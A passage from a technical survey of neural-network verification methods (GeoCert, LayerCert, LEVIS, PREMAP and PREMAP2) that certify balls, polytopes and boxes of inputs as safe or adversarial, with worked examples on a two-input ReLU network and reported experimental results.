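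GeoCert removes facets from the queue in order of increasing distance from the centre. If a newly added facet contained a point closer to the centre than the facet just removed, the straight line from the centre to that point would leave the previously explored polytopes through a facet that was already in the queue and at least as close as the point. GeoCert would have removed that facet first.

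Everything closer than the latest facet therefore lies in explored polytopes and has the right label, so the distance to that facet is a valid radius at every step. Stopping GeoCert early still gives a correct, though smaller, ball. In the example, the certified radius is 0.07 after one step and 0.64 after two. *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) obtains a similar property for whole regions. Upper and lower bounds on the score margin give an inner and an outer approximation of the region with a given label, and refining the bounds at any stage brings the two approximations closer together.

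GeoCert can start with a larger certified radius given a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that the score margin changes by at most L per unit of distance. If the margin at some point is m, the class boundary must be at least m/L away from that point. Jordan and colleagues add m/L to the distance when they sort the queue, and prove that the final answer remains exact. The search then spends less time in directions where the label is far from changing. In the example, L = 2 and the margin at (1, 0.9) is 1, which certifies a radius of 0.5 before GeoCert crosses any facet. A known point with a different label gives an upper bound on the radius, so GeoCert can skip every facet further away than that point.

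Jordan and colleagues tested GeoCert on 128 handwritten digits and two small networks that distinguish 1s from 7s. They compared it with Fast-Lip, which derives a radius from a Lipschitz constant, and with a mixed-integer program (MIP), an exact optimisation problem that uses a yes-or-no variable for each unit's state.

| Hidden units | Ball | Fast-Lip radius | Exact radius | GeoCert time | MIP time |
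|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | ℓ∞ | 0.136 | 0.191 | 1.3 s | 0.9 s |
| 40 | ℓ∞ | 0.132 | 0.187 | 4.0 s | 0.7 s |
| 70 | ℓ2 | 1.289 | 1.555 | 4.8 s | 4.0 s |
| 40 | ℓ2 | 1.319 | 1.607 | 21.9 s | 5.8 s |

The exact radii are 21 to 42 per cent larger than those from Fast-Lip, but the mixed-integer program finds them sooner than GeoCert in every case. GeoCert's advantage is that it still gives a useful certified radius if it runs out of time. On a network with three hidden layers of 20 units and a limit of five minutes, it certified ℓ2 radii between 1.36 and 2.50 for five digits, compared with 1 or 2 for the mixed-integer program. Part of the difference arises because the mixed-integer program was run only at radii of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on.

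GeoCert explored a modest number of polytopes, averaging 5.1 for the 70-unit network and 90.3 for a 40-unit network trained on all ten digits. Using the Lipschitz constant reduced these averages to 4.2 and 27.5. The number of polytopes explored largely determines how much computation is needed. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the difficulty lies in how many regions are relevant and how their pieces of the class boundary fit together.

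### Using the layers to save work

GeoCert treats all hidden units alike, although the first layer has a simpler geometry than the others. First-layer hyperplanes run straight across the whole input space, whereas second-layer hyperplanes are straight only within each first-layer region and bend at its boundaries. Each layer's regions are therefore nested within those of the previous layer. *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness* (Lim, Urtasun and Yumer, 2020) uses this nesting in an algorithm called LayerCert. The algorithm takes the nearest first-layer region, computes the distances to its first-layer neighbours, then moves to the second-layer region inside it that is closest to the centre, and so on through the layers.

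Computing the distance to a first-layer region uses only that layer's inequalities, and the result applies to all the smaller regions inside. Lim and colleagues prove that, barring ties in distance, each optimisation problem LayerCert solves can be matched to a distinct GeoCert problem that has all of its constraints and possibly more. LayerCert also discards a region and everything nested in it if a quickly computed bound shows that no class boundary passes through it. CROWN's linear lower bound on the margin narrows the search further, since the margin can reach zero only where the bound is zero or less.

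The tests used 100 images of the digits 1 and 7 and twelve networks with up to 200 hidden units. For the network with two hidden layers of 20 units, Lim and colleagues report that GeoCert solved 488 optimisation problems per image and took 22.9 seconds. Basic LayerCert solved 228 in 8.6 seconds, and the version with both kinds of bounds solved 117 in 5.8 seconds. For the network with three hidden layers of 50 units, every method exceeded the half-hour limit on at least one image. Fromherz, Fredrikson and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification*, instead made each step faster by analysing the regions around a point with simple geometric projections, which a graphics processor can compute in parallel. The gain is largest for ℓ2 balls.

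### Visiting every region in a given area

*Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Xu, Vaughan and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm that visits all the activation regions in a bounded area without sorting them by distance. The algorithm flips one unit's state at a time, uses a linear program to check whether any input in the area has the resulting pattern, and if so adds the pattern to a list. Like LayerCert, it uses the nesting of the layers.

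Most activation patterns never occur. In one example, a network with two inputs and 20 hidden units has only 91 regions in its box, although 20 units allow more than a million patterns. To save further checks, the algorithm first discards the hyperplanes that miss the area. If T hyperplanes remain in a network with one hidden layer, it has at most 2^T patterns to consider.

The same search finds the nearest point with a different label by solving a convex problem within each region. Each time the algorithm finds such a point, it restricts the search to closer points. When no unvisited region is left, the last distance is exact. Until then, it is only an upper bound on the radius, so stopping the search early can give a ball that contains points with a different label, whereas stopping GeoCert early still gives a correct ball.

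Xu, Vaughan and colleagues applied the method to the 45 collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 hidden units, that Katz and colleagues had studied. For two of the three safety properties they tested, the algorithm identified every network that violated the property by searching only the first region. For the third, it found most violations within 10,000 regions. They also tested 50 handwritten digits on a network with 60 hidden units. The network was not robust for 11 of the digits, even when each pixel could change by only 0.01. With changes of up to 0.05, many adversarial examples lay in the same region as the original image, but in other cases the algorithm visited more than 10,000 regions before it found one.

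Such counts limit these methods to small networks or small neighbourhoods. *Hyperlyve* (2026) runs the enumeration in parallel to certify the stability of control systems.

### LEVIS: finding the nearest violation with a solver

Chehade, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LEVIS*, do not list regions at all. They write the network's equations as constraints and ask a solver for the nearest violating point, meaning the nearest input at which the required property fails. For a centre c and a property f(x) > 0, the problem is

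minimise ‖x − c‖ subject to f(x) ≤ 0.

If x* is the solution, the interior of the ball around c with radius ‖x* − c‖ contains no violating point. For an adversarial region, f is the function g, and for a safe region, f is the score margin over a rival class.

The solver needs linear constraints, and ReLUs are not linear. The usual remedy is a binary variable a for each unit, equal to 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. With a constant M at least as large as any pre-activation in absolute value, the constraints

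h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ z + M(1 − a), h ≤ M·a

force h = z when a = 1 and h = 0 when a = 0. This is a mixed-integer program, and its solution is the exact radius across however many activation regions the ball covers. If the solver runs out of time, the safe radius is the lower bound it has proved so far. The distance to the best violating point it has found may be too large.

LEVIS also needs violating points in chosen directions. Suppose b is a known violating point near c. Let d be a vector that points from b towards c, and q a random vector perpendicular to d. The directional version adds the constraints

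x = c + kφ, k > 0, φ = d·cos θ + q·sin θ,

so that the solver looks for the first violation along a ray from c. With θ = 0° the ray runs directly away from b, and with θ = 90° it runs at a right angle to that line.

### LEVIS-α: moving the centre

LEVIS-α moves the centre to make room for a larger ball. It looks for pairs of violating points on opposite sides of the centre, along several perpendicular lines, and takes the average of all these points as the new centre. It repeats this until the radius hardly changes.

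In the two-input network, the search starts at (1, 0), uses ℓ∞ balls, which are squares in two dimensions, and counts the edges of the box as violations. The violating points are (1/2, 0) and (2, 0) along the first axis, and (1, 1) and (1, −1) along the second. Their average, (1.125, 0), becomes the new centre, and the radius rises from 0.5 to 0.625. The next two steps give radii of 0.688 and 0.719, and the centre converges to (1.25, 0), where the radius is 0.75. The final square touches the class boundary x1 = 1/2 on one side and the edge of the box on the other.

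Chehade and colleagues state as a theorem that LEVIS-α converges in any bounded region to a ball that touches the boundary in at least two places, but their proof covers only convex regions. They note that if a narrow passage joins two wide parts of a region, the centre can jump back and forth forever, though they conjecture that this is rare. In a non-convex region, the average of several violating points can also lie outside the region, where the radius is zero. A ball that touches the boundary twice is not necessarily the largest possible. In a wedge, for example, a ball can touch both sides even though a larger one would fit nearer the wide end.

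The published algorithm returns the newest centre with the radius computed for the previous one. To be certain of the final ball, one therefore has to solve the program once more at the final centre.

### LEVIS-β: a union of balls

A single ball leaves out most of an irregular region, so LEVIS-β collects many. It computes the largest ball around the current centre and then searches in another direction for a violating point b. The next centre lies on the line towards b, at 99 per cent of the ball's radius. If an earlier ball already covers this point, LEVIS-β moves it halfway towards b, and repeats this until the point is outside all the balls or very close to b. Since b is the first violation in that direction, every point before it on the line has the required property. When a ball is tiny, the algorithm samples a new starting point elsewhere, so it can reach disconnected parts of the region.

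Each ball is a convex inner approximation, but the union of the balls need not be convex. The 92 per cent limit on any single convex set in the two-input network therefore does not apply to LEVIS-β.

### Results on power flow and images

The main tests used a small network that sets the output of three generators in a standard power grid model. The network's inputs are the demands at three points, nominally 125, 90 and 100 megawatts. The required property is that the generators stay within their limits. The baseline divides the margin by a Lipschitz constant.

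| Ball | Lipschitz radius | LEVIS radius, fixed centre | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 4.52 | 16.24 | 3.6 |
| ℓ2 | 12.88 | 28.12 | 2.2 |
| ℓ1 | 4.80 | 47.28 | 9.9 |

The baseline is weak because its Lipschitz constant is the product of the norms of all the weight matrices, which usually overestimates how steeply a network can change. The LEVIS radii are exact for a fixed centre, so GeoCert or any other exact method would have found the same radii.

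The ℓ∞ ball is a cube in which each demand can change by up to 16.24 MW. The training data varied each demand by 10 per cent, or at most 12.5 MW, so the cube extends beyond the data. The certificate guarantees that the network's outputs stay within the limits throughout the cube, but not that they are good solutions to the power-flow problem.

Chehade and colleagues chose cubes for LEVIS-β because cubes leave fewer gaps when they overlap. They also report that the cube had the largest volume of the three shapes, but the radii in the table imply that it had the smallest, at about 34,000 cubic megawatts, compared with 93,000 for the ℓ2 ball and 141,000 for the ℓ1 ball, which is an octahedron.

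Moving the centre with LEVIS-α produced radii 3 to 9 times those of two baselines, the exact ball at the original centre and the Lipschitz ball. LEVIS-β collected 52 balls with radii from 0.10 to 23.58 and a median of 0.42. Most of the small balls were close to the boundary. The largest ball has more than 170,000 times the volume of the median one, so a few balls account for nearly all the certified volume. On MNIST most radii were below 0.07. Chehade and colleagues plot the radii and centres but do not estimate how much of the region the balls cover.

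### A faster solver with a weaker guarantee

For the image classifiers, Chehade and colleagues replaced most of the binary variables. They wrote each unit's pre-activation as z = p − q and its output as h = p, where p and q are non-negative and at least one of them is zero (a complementarity constraint). The unit is on when p > 0 and off when q > 0. The constraint can be written as p·q ≤ 0. A solver for smooth problems can handle this inequality once the 0 is relaxed to about 0.00001.

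Such a solver finds a local minimum, a violating point with no closer violating point in its immediate surroundings. LEVIS then fixes the units that are clearly on or off at that point and solves a smaller mixed-integer program with binary variables only for the undecided units. This took 1.34 seconds on MNIST, compared with 10.48 seconds for the full program with bounds from CROWN. On CIFAR-10 it took 5.96 seconds instead of 17.47.

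If the first step fixes a unit in the wrong state, the second step cannot correct it. Chehade and colleagues say that the answer is globally optimal, and the ball therefore correct, if the fixed units keep the same states throughout the ball. This is a strong condition. When the first step fixes every unit, the condition requires the whole ball to lie in one activation region, where the hyperplane distances would have given the radius without a solver. It would also be enough for the true nearest violation to have the assumed states, but checking that directly requires the exact search that the faster method was meant to avoid.

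The two-input network shows how the method can fail. If we ignore the edges of the box and search for the adversarial point nearest to the safe point (0, 0.4) in the ℓ2 norm, (0.5, 0.4) is a local minimum at distance 0.5. Both units are clearly on there, so the reduced program fixes both and confirms 0.5 as the minimum distance. But the nearest adversarial point is (0.3, 0.7), at distance 0.42, where h2 is off. The supposedly safe ball of radius 0.5 therefore contains adversarial points such as (0.35, 0.7), where g = 0.05.

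This error makes the certified ball too large and therefore unsound, unlike the looseness of linear relaxation. The risk applies to the image experiments. For the power-flow network, Chehade and colleagues used the full mixed-integer program, which is exact up to the solver's numerical tolerance.

Chehade and colleagues report an optimality gap of 0.004 for MNIST and 0.0009 for CIFAR-10, which is evidence that the fast solver came close to the true minimum in these tests. The tests were narrow. They started from a single test image, and the MNIST network had only 100 ReLUs, since the reported 894 neurons include 784 inputs and 10 outputs. The reported gaps do not limit the error for another image, centre or network. Even a small error can make a ball unsound, because a slightly overstated radius can include a violation. For the digit they use as an illustration, the nearest violating image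 was 0.1 away, so an absolute error of 0.004 would be 4 per cent of the radius.

The fast solver is still useful for proposing a ball. A complete verifier can then check that ball, though the check uses up some of the time the fast solver saved.

### The cost of a fixed centre and equal radii

Letting a ball centered at the adversarial point (1, 0) cross activation boundaries does not make it larger, because the class boundary x1 = 1/2 already limits its radius. A larger region is possible if the center moves or if the radii can differ between inputs. The table gives the largest squares and the largest box in the adversarial region of the two-input network.

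| Set | Horizontal range | Vertical range | Area | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square centred at (1, 0) | 0.5 to 1.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 1 | 31% |
| Free square within one activation region | 0.67 to 2 | −0.67 to 0.67 | 1.78 | 55% |
| Free square across regions | 0.5 to 2 | −0.75 to 0.75 | 2.25 | 69% |
| Box with a separate width per feature | 0.5 to 2 | −1 to 1 | 3 | 92% |

LEVIS-α converges to the square of area 2.25. The square's left corners lie in regions where only one unit is on, so a method confined to one activation region could not have certified it.

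One advantage of a fixed centre is that the ball always contains the original input. LEVIS-α does not guarantee this for its final ball, though the square around (1.25, 0) happens to contain (1, 0). Someone contesting a decision has little use for a large region that leaves out their own case.

Equal radii leave more of a region uncovered as the number of features grows. The free square cannot grow beyond 0.75 because it has no room left horizontally, although it still has room vertically. Suppose a region is a box with 20 features, 19 of which can vary over an interval of length 1 and one over an interval of length 0.1. The box has volume 0.1. The largest ℓ∞ ball inside it has sides of length 0.1, so its volume is 0.1²⁰.

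## Polytopes from linear bounds on the network

A polytope can extend further in some directions than in others, and linear relaxation produces one without requiring a choice of centre or radius. A linear lower bound L over a set of inputs certifies the part of the set where L is positive, which is often not the whole set.

### From a bound to a polytope

Let C be a box of inputs and L a linear function with L(x) ≤ g(x) for every x in C. At any point of C where L(x) ≥ 0, g(x) is at least 0 too, so the wrong label wins or ties. The set

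P = {x in C : L(x) ≥ 0}

is therefore an inner approximation of the adversarial region. It is convex because it is the intersection of a box and a half-space, which consists of all the points on one side of a hyperplane.

If the wrong label is compared with K other labels, g is the smallest of its margins over them. CROWN computes a linear lower bound Lᵢ for each margin, and P is the set of points in C where every Lᵢ ≥ 0. Each of these inequalities defines one half-space. Unlike the polytope of an activation region, P needs no inequalities for the hidden units.

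The restriction to C is necessary because the upper line for an uncertain unit lies above the ReLU only when the pre-activation is between l and u. Outside C, the pre-activation can leave this interval, so L can exceed g.

*Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023) presents an algorithm built on this step. A preimage is the set of inputs that a network maps into a given set of outputs, so adversarial and safe regions are both preimages. In *PREMAP*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended the algorithm and gave it that name. PARADE, a method that shrinks boxes until a verifier accepts them, uses the same kind of linear bounds.

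### Choosing slopes for volume

Each uncertain unit has a lower line a·z, and any slope a between 0 and 1 is valid. In the two-input network, both units are uncertain on the full box, and slopes a1 and a2 give

L(x) = a1(x1 + x2) + a2(x1 − x2) − 1.

| Slopes (a1, a2) | Polytope within the box | Area | Minimum of L over the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | empty | 0 | −1 |
| (1, 0) | x1 + x2 ≥ 1 | 2 | −2 |
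| (1/2, 1/2) | x1 ≥ 1 | 2 | −1 |
| (1, 1) | x1 ≥ 1/2 | 3 | −1 |

A robustness verifier chooses slopes that maximize the minimum of L. The slopes (0, 0) and (1, 1) give the same minimum, but (0, 0) certifies nothing, while (1, 1) certifies an area of 3. PREMAP therefore chooses slopes that make the polytope's volume large.

If a1 stays at 1 and a2 rises from 0 to 1, the polytope's edge rotates about the point (1/2, 1/2) and the area grows from 2 to 3. This is the largest area that any convex set can certify here. The polytope on which the network is exactly linear has an area of 2.75.

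Computing a polytope's volume exactly is slow in high dimensions, so Zhang and colleagues estimate it. They draw N random points from C, find the share that lie in P and multiply it by the volume of C. This estimate changes only in jumps as the slopes change, so its gradient is zero between jumps and gradient methods can't use it. For instance, if both slopes are equal and below 1/4, the polytope is empty and stays empty after a small change in the slopes.

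Two substitutions make the estimate smooth. The sigmoid function σ(y) = 1/(1 + e^(−y)), which rises gradually from 0 to 1, replaces the yes-or-no count. A smooth approximation replaces the minimum over the rivals. The objective is then

(vol(C)/N) · Σⱼ σ(−log Σᵢ exp(−Lᵢ(xⱼ))),

where j runs over the sampled points and i over the rivals. Points just outside the polytope now contribute more than points far outside it, so the gradient shows how to move the edges outwards. The algorithm follows the gradient and moves any slope that leaves the interval [0, 1] back to its nearest end.

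The smooth objective is a poor measure of volume. With slopes (0, 0), the polytope is empty but the objective is 1.08. But the objective only guides the choice of slopes, and any slopes in [0, 1] give a valid bound.

### Splitting the input set

One polytope rarely covers most of a complicated region. PREMAP divides the input set and computes a polytope for each piece:

1. Compute a polytope for the whole box and optimise its slopes.
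2. For each piece, estimate how much of the true region its polytope misses, and choose the piece that misses most.
3. Split that piece in two, either by halving one feature's interval or by fixing one ReLU as on in one part and off in the other.
4. Compute new bounds and a new polytope for each part.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the estimated coverage reaches a target or the number of steps reaches a limit.

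The result is a union of non-overlapping polytopes. Each is valid by itself, so one can stop the algorithm at any time and keep the polytopes it has found.

The 2023 algorithm tries splitting on each feature and picks the split that gives the largest total volume. At first, the polytopes are often empty whichever feature it tries, so it has no basis for choosing. PREMAP uses the sigmoid score here too, which reduced the number of polytopes by 44 per cent on average and the computing time by 51 per cent across the control tasks. For ReLU splits, both versions choose the unit whose on and off parts are closest in volume.

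The following table shows the effect of different splits on the two-input network, with the best slopes in each piece.

| Splits | Non-empty polytopes | Total area | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | 92% |
| x2 = 0 | 2 | 3 | 92% |
| State of h1 | 2 | 3.125 | 96% |
| x2 = 0 and x2 = ±1/2 | 4 | 3.25 | 100% |
| States of h1 and h2 | 3 | 3.25 | 100% |

Splitting at x2 = 0 does not increase the area covered, even though it fixes the sign of one unit's input in each half. In the upper half, x1 + x2 cannot be negative, so the lower bound on h1 can be exact. Only the slope of the lower bound on h2 is left to choose, and the polytope's edge passes through (1/2, 1/2) whatever that slope is. Since this point is at half the height of the piece, tilting the edge around it leaves the area unchanged. Halving each piece again, at x2 = ±1/2, recovers the whole region.

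Fixing the state of h1 immediately adds an area of 0.125. Fixing both states makes the bounds exact, and the resulting three polytopes are the same pieces that enumerating all activation patterns would give.

### Multipliers for split units

Fixing a unit's state removes that unit's relaxation error. It also restricts the inputs, which should tighten the bounds on the rest of the network, but the 2023 algorithm did not use this restriction. Solving two linear programs for every other unit would use it but would require a lot of computation. PREMAP instead adapts a technique from β-CROWN, a verifier that attaches a multiplier β ≥ 0 to each split unit.

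Suppose a split has fixed a unit as on, so its pre-activation z is at least 0 throughout the piece. When CROWN's backward pass reaches this unit's layer, PREMAP subtracts βz, where β is a nonnegative multiplier. The result is still a valid lower bound because βz cannot be negative on this piece. If the unit is off, PREMAP adds βz, which cannot be positive. PREMAP then optimises all the multipliers together with the slopes.

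Lowering the bound at this layer can raise it at the input. Suppose the bound contains the term z, and the best available lower bound on z in terms of the inputs is a linear function that is negative on part of the piece. Without the multiplier, that function replaces z. With β = 1, z cancels, which gives a higher bound wherever the function is negative. For a first-layer unit, z is already an exact linear function of the input, so the multiplier cannot improve the bound this way. The best multiplier in the two-input network is therefore 0.

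Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on an MNIST classifier with hidden layers of 100 units. They allowed each pixel of an image to change by a fixed amount and certified part of the safe region, with a target coverage of 75 per cent.

| Change per pixel | Polytopes without β | Polytopes with β | Coverage without β | Coverage with β | Time without β | Time with β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
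| 0.07 | 247 | 40 | 75.2% | 75.6% | 131 s | 29 s |
| 0.08 | 522 | 290 | 75.1% | 75.1% | 306 s | 218 s |
| 0.09 | 733 | 563 | 16.5% | 75.1% | 507 s | 366 s |

PREMAP can also compute outer approximations by using linear upper bounds instead of lower ones. The optimised multipliers for these were almost always close to 0 and made no difference.

### What the algorithm proves and what it estimates

Sampling guides the choice of slopes, pieces and splits, but the proof that a polytope lies inside the true region does not depend on the samples, so an unlucky sample only makes the polytope smaller.

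Zhang and colleagues also prove that a split never reduces the total certified volume. The proof does not cover the random optimisation of slopes, which could in practice produce a worse bound after a split. Keeping the old bound wherever it is better prevents this, since that bound remains valid on both parts.

The boundary of a ReLU split in a later layer bends where earlier units change state, so PREMAP replaces it with a flat one derived from linear bounds on the unit's pre-activation z. A cautious version would admit a point to the "on" piece only if a lower bound on z is at least 0 there, and to the "off" piece only if an upper bound is at most 0, leaving the strip between them uncovered. Zhang and colleagues write that any linear function between the two bounds can serve as the dividing plane. This keeps the polytopes from overlapping, but it can put a point where the unit is on into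 the piece whose bound assumes the unit is off, and the soundness proof does not cover such a point.

PREMAP's successor, PREMAP2 (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025, *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*), avoids this problem. It defines each piece by the actual states of the split units together with the linear bounds. The pieces are then safe, but a piece that depends on a later unit can have a bent edge, so it may not be convex.

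Coverage is always an estimate in these experiments, because the volumes of the polytopes and the true region are both calculated from random samples.

### Proving that at least 90 per cent of a set is safe

A yes-or-no verifier rejects a set of inputs if a single point in it gets the wrong label. The volume of an inner approximation can be used to prove a weaker but often useful statement, such as "at least 90 per cent of this set is safe". Zhang and colleagues call this a quantitative property. Given an input set I, a condition on the output and a share p, the property holds if the inputs that meet the condition make up at least a share p of the volume of I. The polytopes do not overlap and all lie inside the true region, so the property holds if their volumes sum to at least p times the volume of I.

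This share differs from coverage, which compares the polytopes with the true region instead of with I. In the two-input network, the single polytope of area 3 has a coverage of 92 per cent but fills only 75 per cent of the box. The algorithm therefore needs to split to prove that at least 80 per cent of the box is adversarial. Fixing h1 raises the certified share to 78 per cent, and fixing h2 as well raises it to 81.25 per cent, which is enough to prove the claim. The same two splits disprove a claim of 85 per cent, because the polytopes then fill the whole adversarial region. Given enough time, ReLU splitting always reaches a definite answer, but input splitting may never do so.

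The 2023 algorithm estimates the volume at each step and, once the estimate reaches the required share, computes the exact volume before it answers "yes". With this check, Zhang and colleagues used two polytopes to prove that a network for choosing one of four parking areas gives the correct answer on at least 95.2 per cent of the first area. They also studied a collision-avoidance network in a scenario where the two aircraft are moving apart vertically and the right advice is "clear of conflict". They used six polytopes to prove that the network gives this advice on at least 90.8 per cent of the input set. The computations took 0.9 and 5.6 seconds respectively.

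The algorithm printed in *PREMAP* tests only the estimated volume, although its soundness proof assumes the exact one. A "yes" answer is therefore statistical, but it can still be strong. If 91 per cent of the samples fall inside the polytopes, about 35,000 independent samples are enough for 99.9 per cent confidence that the true share is at least 90 per cent (by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error). This sample size does not depend on the dimension. The samples must be new, because the optimiser has fitted the slopes to the old ones.

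The other 9.2 per cent of the collision-avoidance inputs may get the wrong advice, or may get the right advice but not be covered by the polytopes. Volume also treats all inputs as equally likely, but PREMAP2 lets the user weight the samples so common or dangerous inputs count for more.

Björklund and colleagues used such weights to check whether an income classifier with 15 hidden units favours men. They weighted the inputs by a statistical model of the population. On average over repeated runs, the share predicted to have a high income was between 51.1 and 53.2 per cent for women and between 66.9 and 68.5 per cent for men. They conclude that the difference always exceeds their limit of 15 percentage points, but the averages do not establish this, because they allow any difference from 13.7 to 17.4 points.

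### Experiments with few inputs

Zhang and colleagues compared PREMAP with an exact method that enumerates the linear pieces of the network. They set the target coverage at 90 per cent and reported averages over four output labels for the parking task and nine networks for collision avoidance.

| Task | Hidden units | Exact method: polytopes | Exact method: time | PREMAP: polytopes | PREMAP: time | PREMAP: coverage |
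|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 20 | 13 | 3,175 s | 4 | 1.1 s | 94.5% |
| Collision avoidance | 21 | 131 | 6,363 s | 15 | 10.8 s | 90.8% |

Leaving out a tenth of the region or less made the computation hundreds or thousands of times faster. The exact method could not handle the larger control networks, which have four to eight inputs and two hidden layers of 64 or 256 units. PREMAP reached its target of 75 per cent coverage on all of them, taking between 13 seconds and 10 minutes.

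Input splits work better than ReLU splits when there are few inputs, because halving one feature's interval can settle whether many ReLUs are active at once. On a task of balancing a pole on a cart, PREMAP needed 3 polytopes with input splits and 106 with ReLU splits. On a task where an aircraft has to rejoin its leader, it needed 2 with input splits and 226 with ReLU splits. Trying every feature takes too much computation for images, so PREMAP splits on ReLUs for those.

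PREMAP can also give useful results when a yes-or-no verifier gives little or no information. Zhang and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on an MNIST image with changes of up to 0.04 per pixel, and it returned "unknown" after 267 seconds. PREMAP took 3 seconds to find two polytopes that contained every sampled point. This does not prove that there are no adversarial examples, because one could lie in a gap too small for the samples to hit. In a pole-balancing task, α,β-CROWN showed that the property fails somewhere in a set of inputs, and PREMAP certified an estimated 94.9 per cent of the region where it holds.

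### PREMAP2 and patch attacks

In a patch attack, the attacker can change a small part of an image in any way, for example by putting a sticker on a traffic sign. With a 6 × 6 patch on a colour image, the attacker can set 108 input values to anything in their range. Björklund and colleagues developed PREMAP2 largely for this problem.

PREMAP2 mainly improves the choice of which unit to split. PREMAP gives priority to units that divide the samples evenly, but an even split may remove little relaxation error. PREMAP2 scores units by several measures of that error. One is the gap between the upper line and the ReLU at z = 0, and others estimate how much the unit's error affects the final bound. Among the many combinations tested, those that included the original even-split rule tended to improve coverage more slowly.

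PREMAP2 also draws more samples when a piece has too few. PREMAP draws one large set at the start, and every split divides it, so after ten even splits each piece has about a thousandth of the samples. With so few, the volume estimates become unreliable and the optimiser may fit the slopes to chance features of the sample. Random points from the whole box would rarely land in a small piece, so PREMAP2 uses hit-and-run sampling. Starting from a point inside a polytope, this method picks a random direction, moves to a random point on the part of that line inside the polytope, and repeats.

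PREMAP2 also uses shortcuts to save time. If all of a piece's samples put a unit in the same state, it can fix that unit and any others like it together, before running the slow optimisation. When Björklund and colleagues switched the improvements off one at a time, they found that the new scores helped most and the shortcuts also helped considerably. Passing the effect of a split back to earlier layers helped only a little, because the extra computation offset part of the gain.

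The main test used GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, with 32 × 32 pixel images from every class. Patches of 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels were placed at random positions. The fully connected network had three hidden layers of 300 units, and the convolutional one had 28,800 ReLUs in its first layer alone. The target for each run was to cover 90 per cent of the safe region within ten minutes. The comparison included ProbSpec, another recent method, which splits only on inputs.

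| Network | Method | Mean coverage | Runs that reached 90% | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | PREMAP2 | 0.88 | 85% | 108.5 s |
| Fully connected | PREMAP | 0.54 | 50% | 309.9 s |
| Fully connected | ProbSpec | 0.31 | 29% | 396.1 s |
| Convolutional | PREMAP2 | 0.71 | 70% | 203.8 s |
| Convolutional | PREMAP | 0.37 | 36% | 392.1 s |
| Convolutional | ProbSpec | 0.12 | 13% | 487.7 s |

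Some of these cases were easy enough for every method to finish without a split. Excluding them, mean coverage on the fully connected network was 0.84 for PREMAP2 and 0.37 for PREMAP. The time limit also understates the runtimes of the slower methods, since a run that would have taken an hour counts as ten minutes. Coverage varied widely between runs. For PREMAP on the fully connected network, the standard deviation was 0.48, which is possible only if most runs ended near full coverage or near none.

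Björklund and colleagues compared the two programs on the control tasks using only ReLU splits. For the pole-balancing network, PREMAP2 reached 78 per cent coverage in 21 seconds, while PREMAP reached 27 per cent in ten minutes. On the aircraft task, both programs ran out of time, PREMAP2 at 47 per cent coverage and PREMAP at zero. Input splits work better for both tasks, so these figures show how much ReLU splitting has improved, not the best available results.

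### Too many pieces

The number of polytopes can rise abruptly as the input set grows. Zhang and colleagues let a patch at the centre of an MNIST image take any values. For a 3 × 3 patch, one polytope covered every sampled point in the set. For a 4 × 4 patch, which has only seven more pixels, 678 polytopes covered 43 per cent of the safe region after more than eight minutes. Patches in the corner could be larger before this happened, presumably because central pixels affect more units. Growth is steadier in the control tasks. Tripling the range of one position in the aircraft task raised the number from 211 to 677.

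### Volume in high dimensions

Coverage is hard to interpret when there are many features. A set with 784 features, such as the pixels of an MNIST image, loses a quarter of its volume if it shrinks by 0.04 per cent in every direction. 75 per cent coverage is therefore very hard to achieve, and a set with 16.5 per cent coverage could be only 0.2 per cent too narrow in each direction.

High coverage of a safe region is weak evidence that a network can resist an attacker. Björklund and colleagues note that most changes to an image do not change its label, so the safe region usually fills nearly all of the allowed set. An attacker looks for the exceptions, and if 90 per cent of the volume is certified, the remaining 10 per cent can still contain many of them. Coverage is more informative about random faults, such as dirt or sensor noise, if the volume is weighted by how often they occur.

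Adversarial regions can be too small for sampling to find. If one fills a millionth of the box, 10,000 uniform samples have a 99 per cent chance of missing it. The estimated volume is then zero, and because PREMAP2 discards pieces in which no sample has the desired label, it may discard those that contain the region. The polytopes remain sound. Starting with a small box around a known adversarial example makes samples much more likely to land in the region.

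PREMAP2 can report a confidence interval for each volume by repeatedly resampling the existing samples with replacement and recalculating the volume. With 2,000 samples per piece, most 90 per cent intervals were less than one percentage point wide. The method fails when every sample lies in the polytope, because every recalculation then gives 100 per cent and the interval has zero width, even though a small part of the set may lie outside.

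### A union is not one convex set

Splitting increases the total volume but gives up the single convex set, which matters to anyone who wants to do more with the region than measure it. Finding the minimum or maximum of a linear function over one polytope takes one linear program. *Fit-LRP* (Yarbrough, Wayment et al., 2026) maximises a linear bound over a non-convex region by cutting the region into K polytopes, solving a linear program for each and taking the largest answer. K is only 4 in its example, where a spacecraft approaches a dock that is excluded from the region. The same maximisation over the 677 polytopes of the aircraft task would take 677 linear programs.

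Ranges that a person could use may also cross the boundaries between pieces. Splitting the two-input network at x2 = 0 gives one polytope above the line and one below. With slopes of 1 in both halves, the two polytopes together form exactly the box 1/2 ≤ x1 ≤ 2, −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1, but neither contains the whole box. Someone who looked only at the piece around their own input would see half of the range over which x2 can vary.

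Splitting can increase total coverage while shrinking the largest convex piece. Without splits, the largest polytope in the example has an area of 3. Fixing both hidden units raises the total to 3.25 but reduces the largest piece to 2.75, and the three input splits reach the same total with no piece larger than 0.875. The unsplit polytope x1 ≥ 1/2 is the best of these results for an explanation in terms of one set of ranges, and it happens to be a box within the allowed inputs.

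## Boxes shrunk until a verifier accepts them

A box is the easiest convex set to interpret. The PARADE method looks for a large box by starting with one that is too big and shrinking it until a verifier can prove that every point in it is adversarial.

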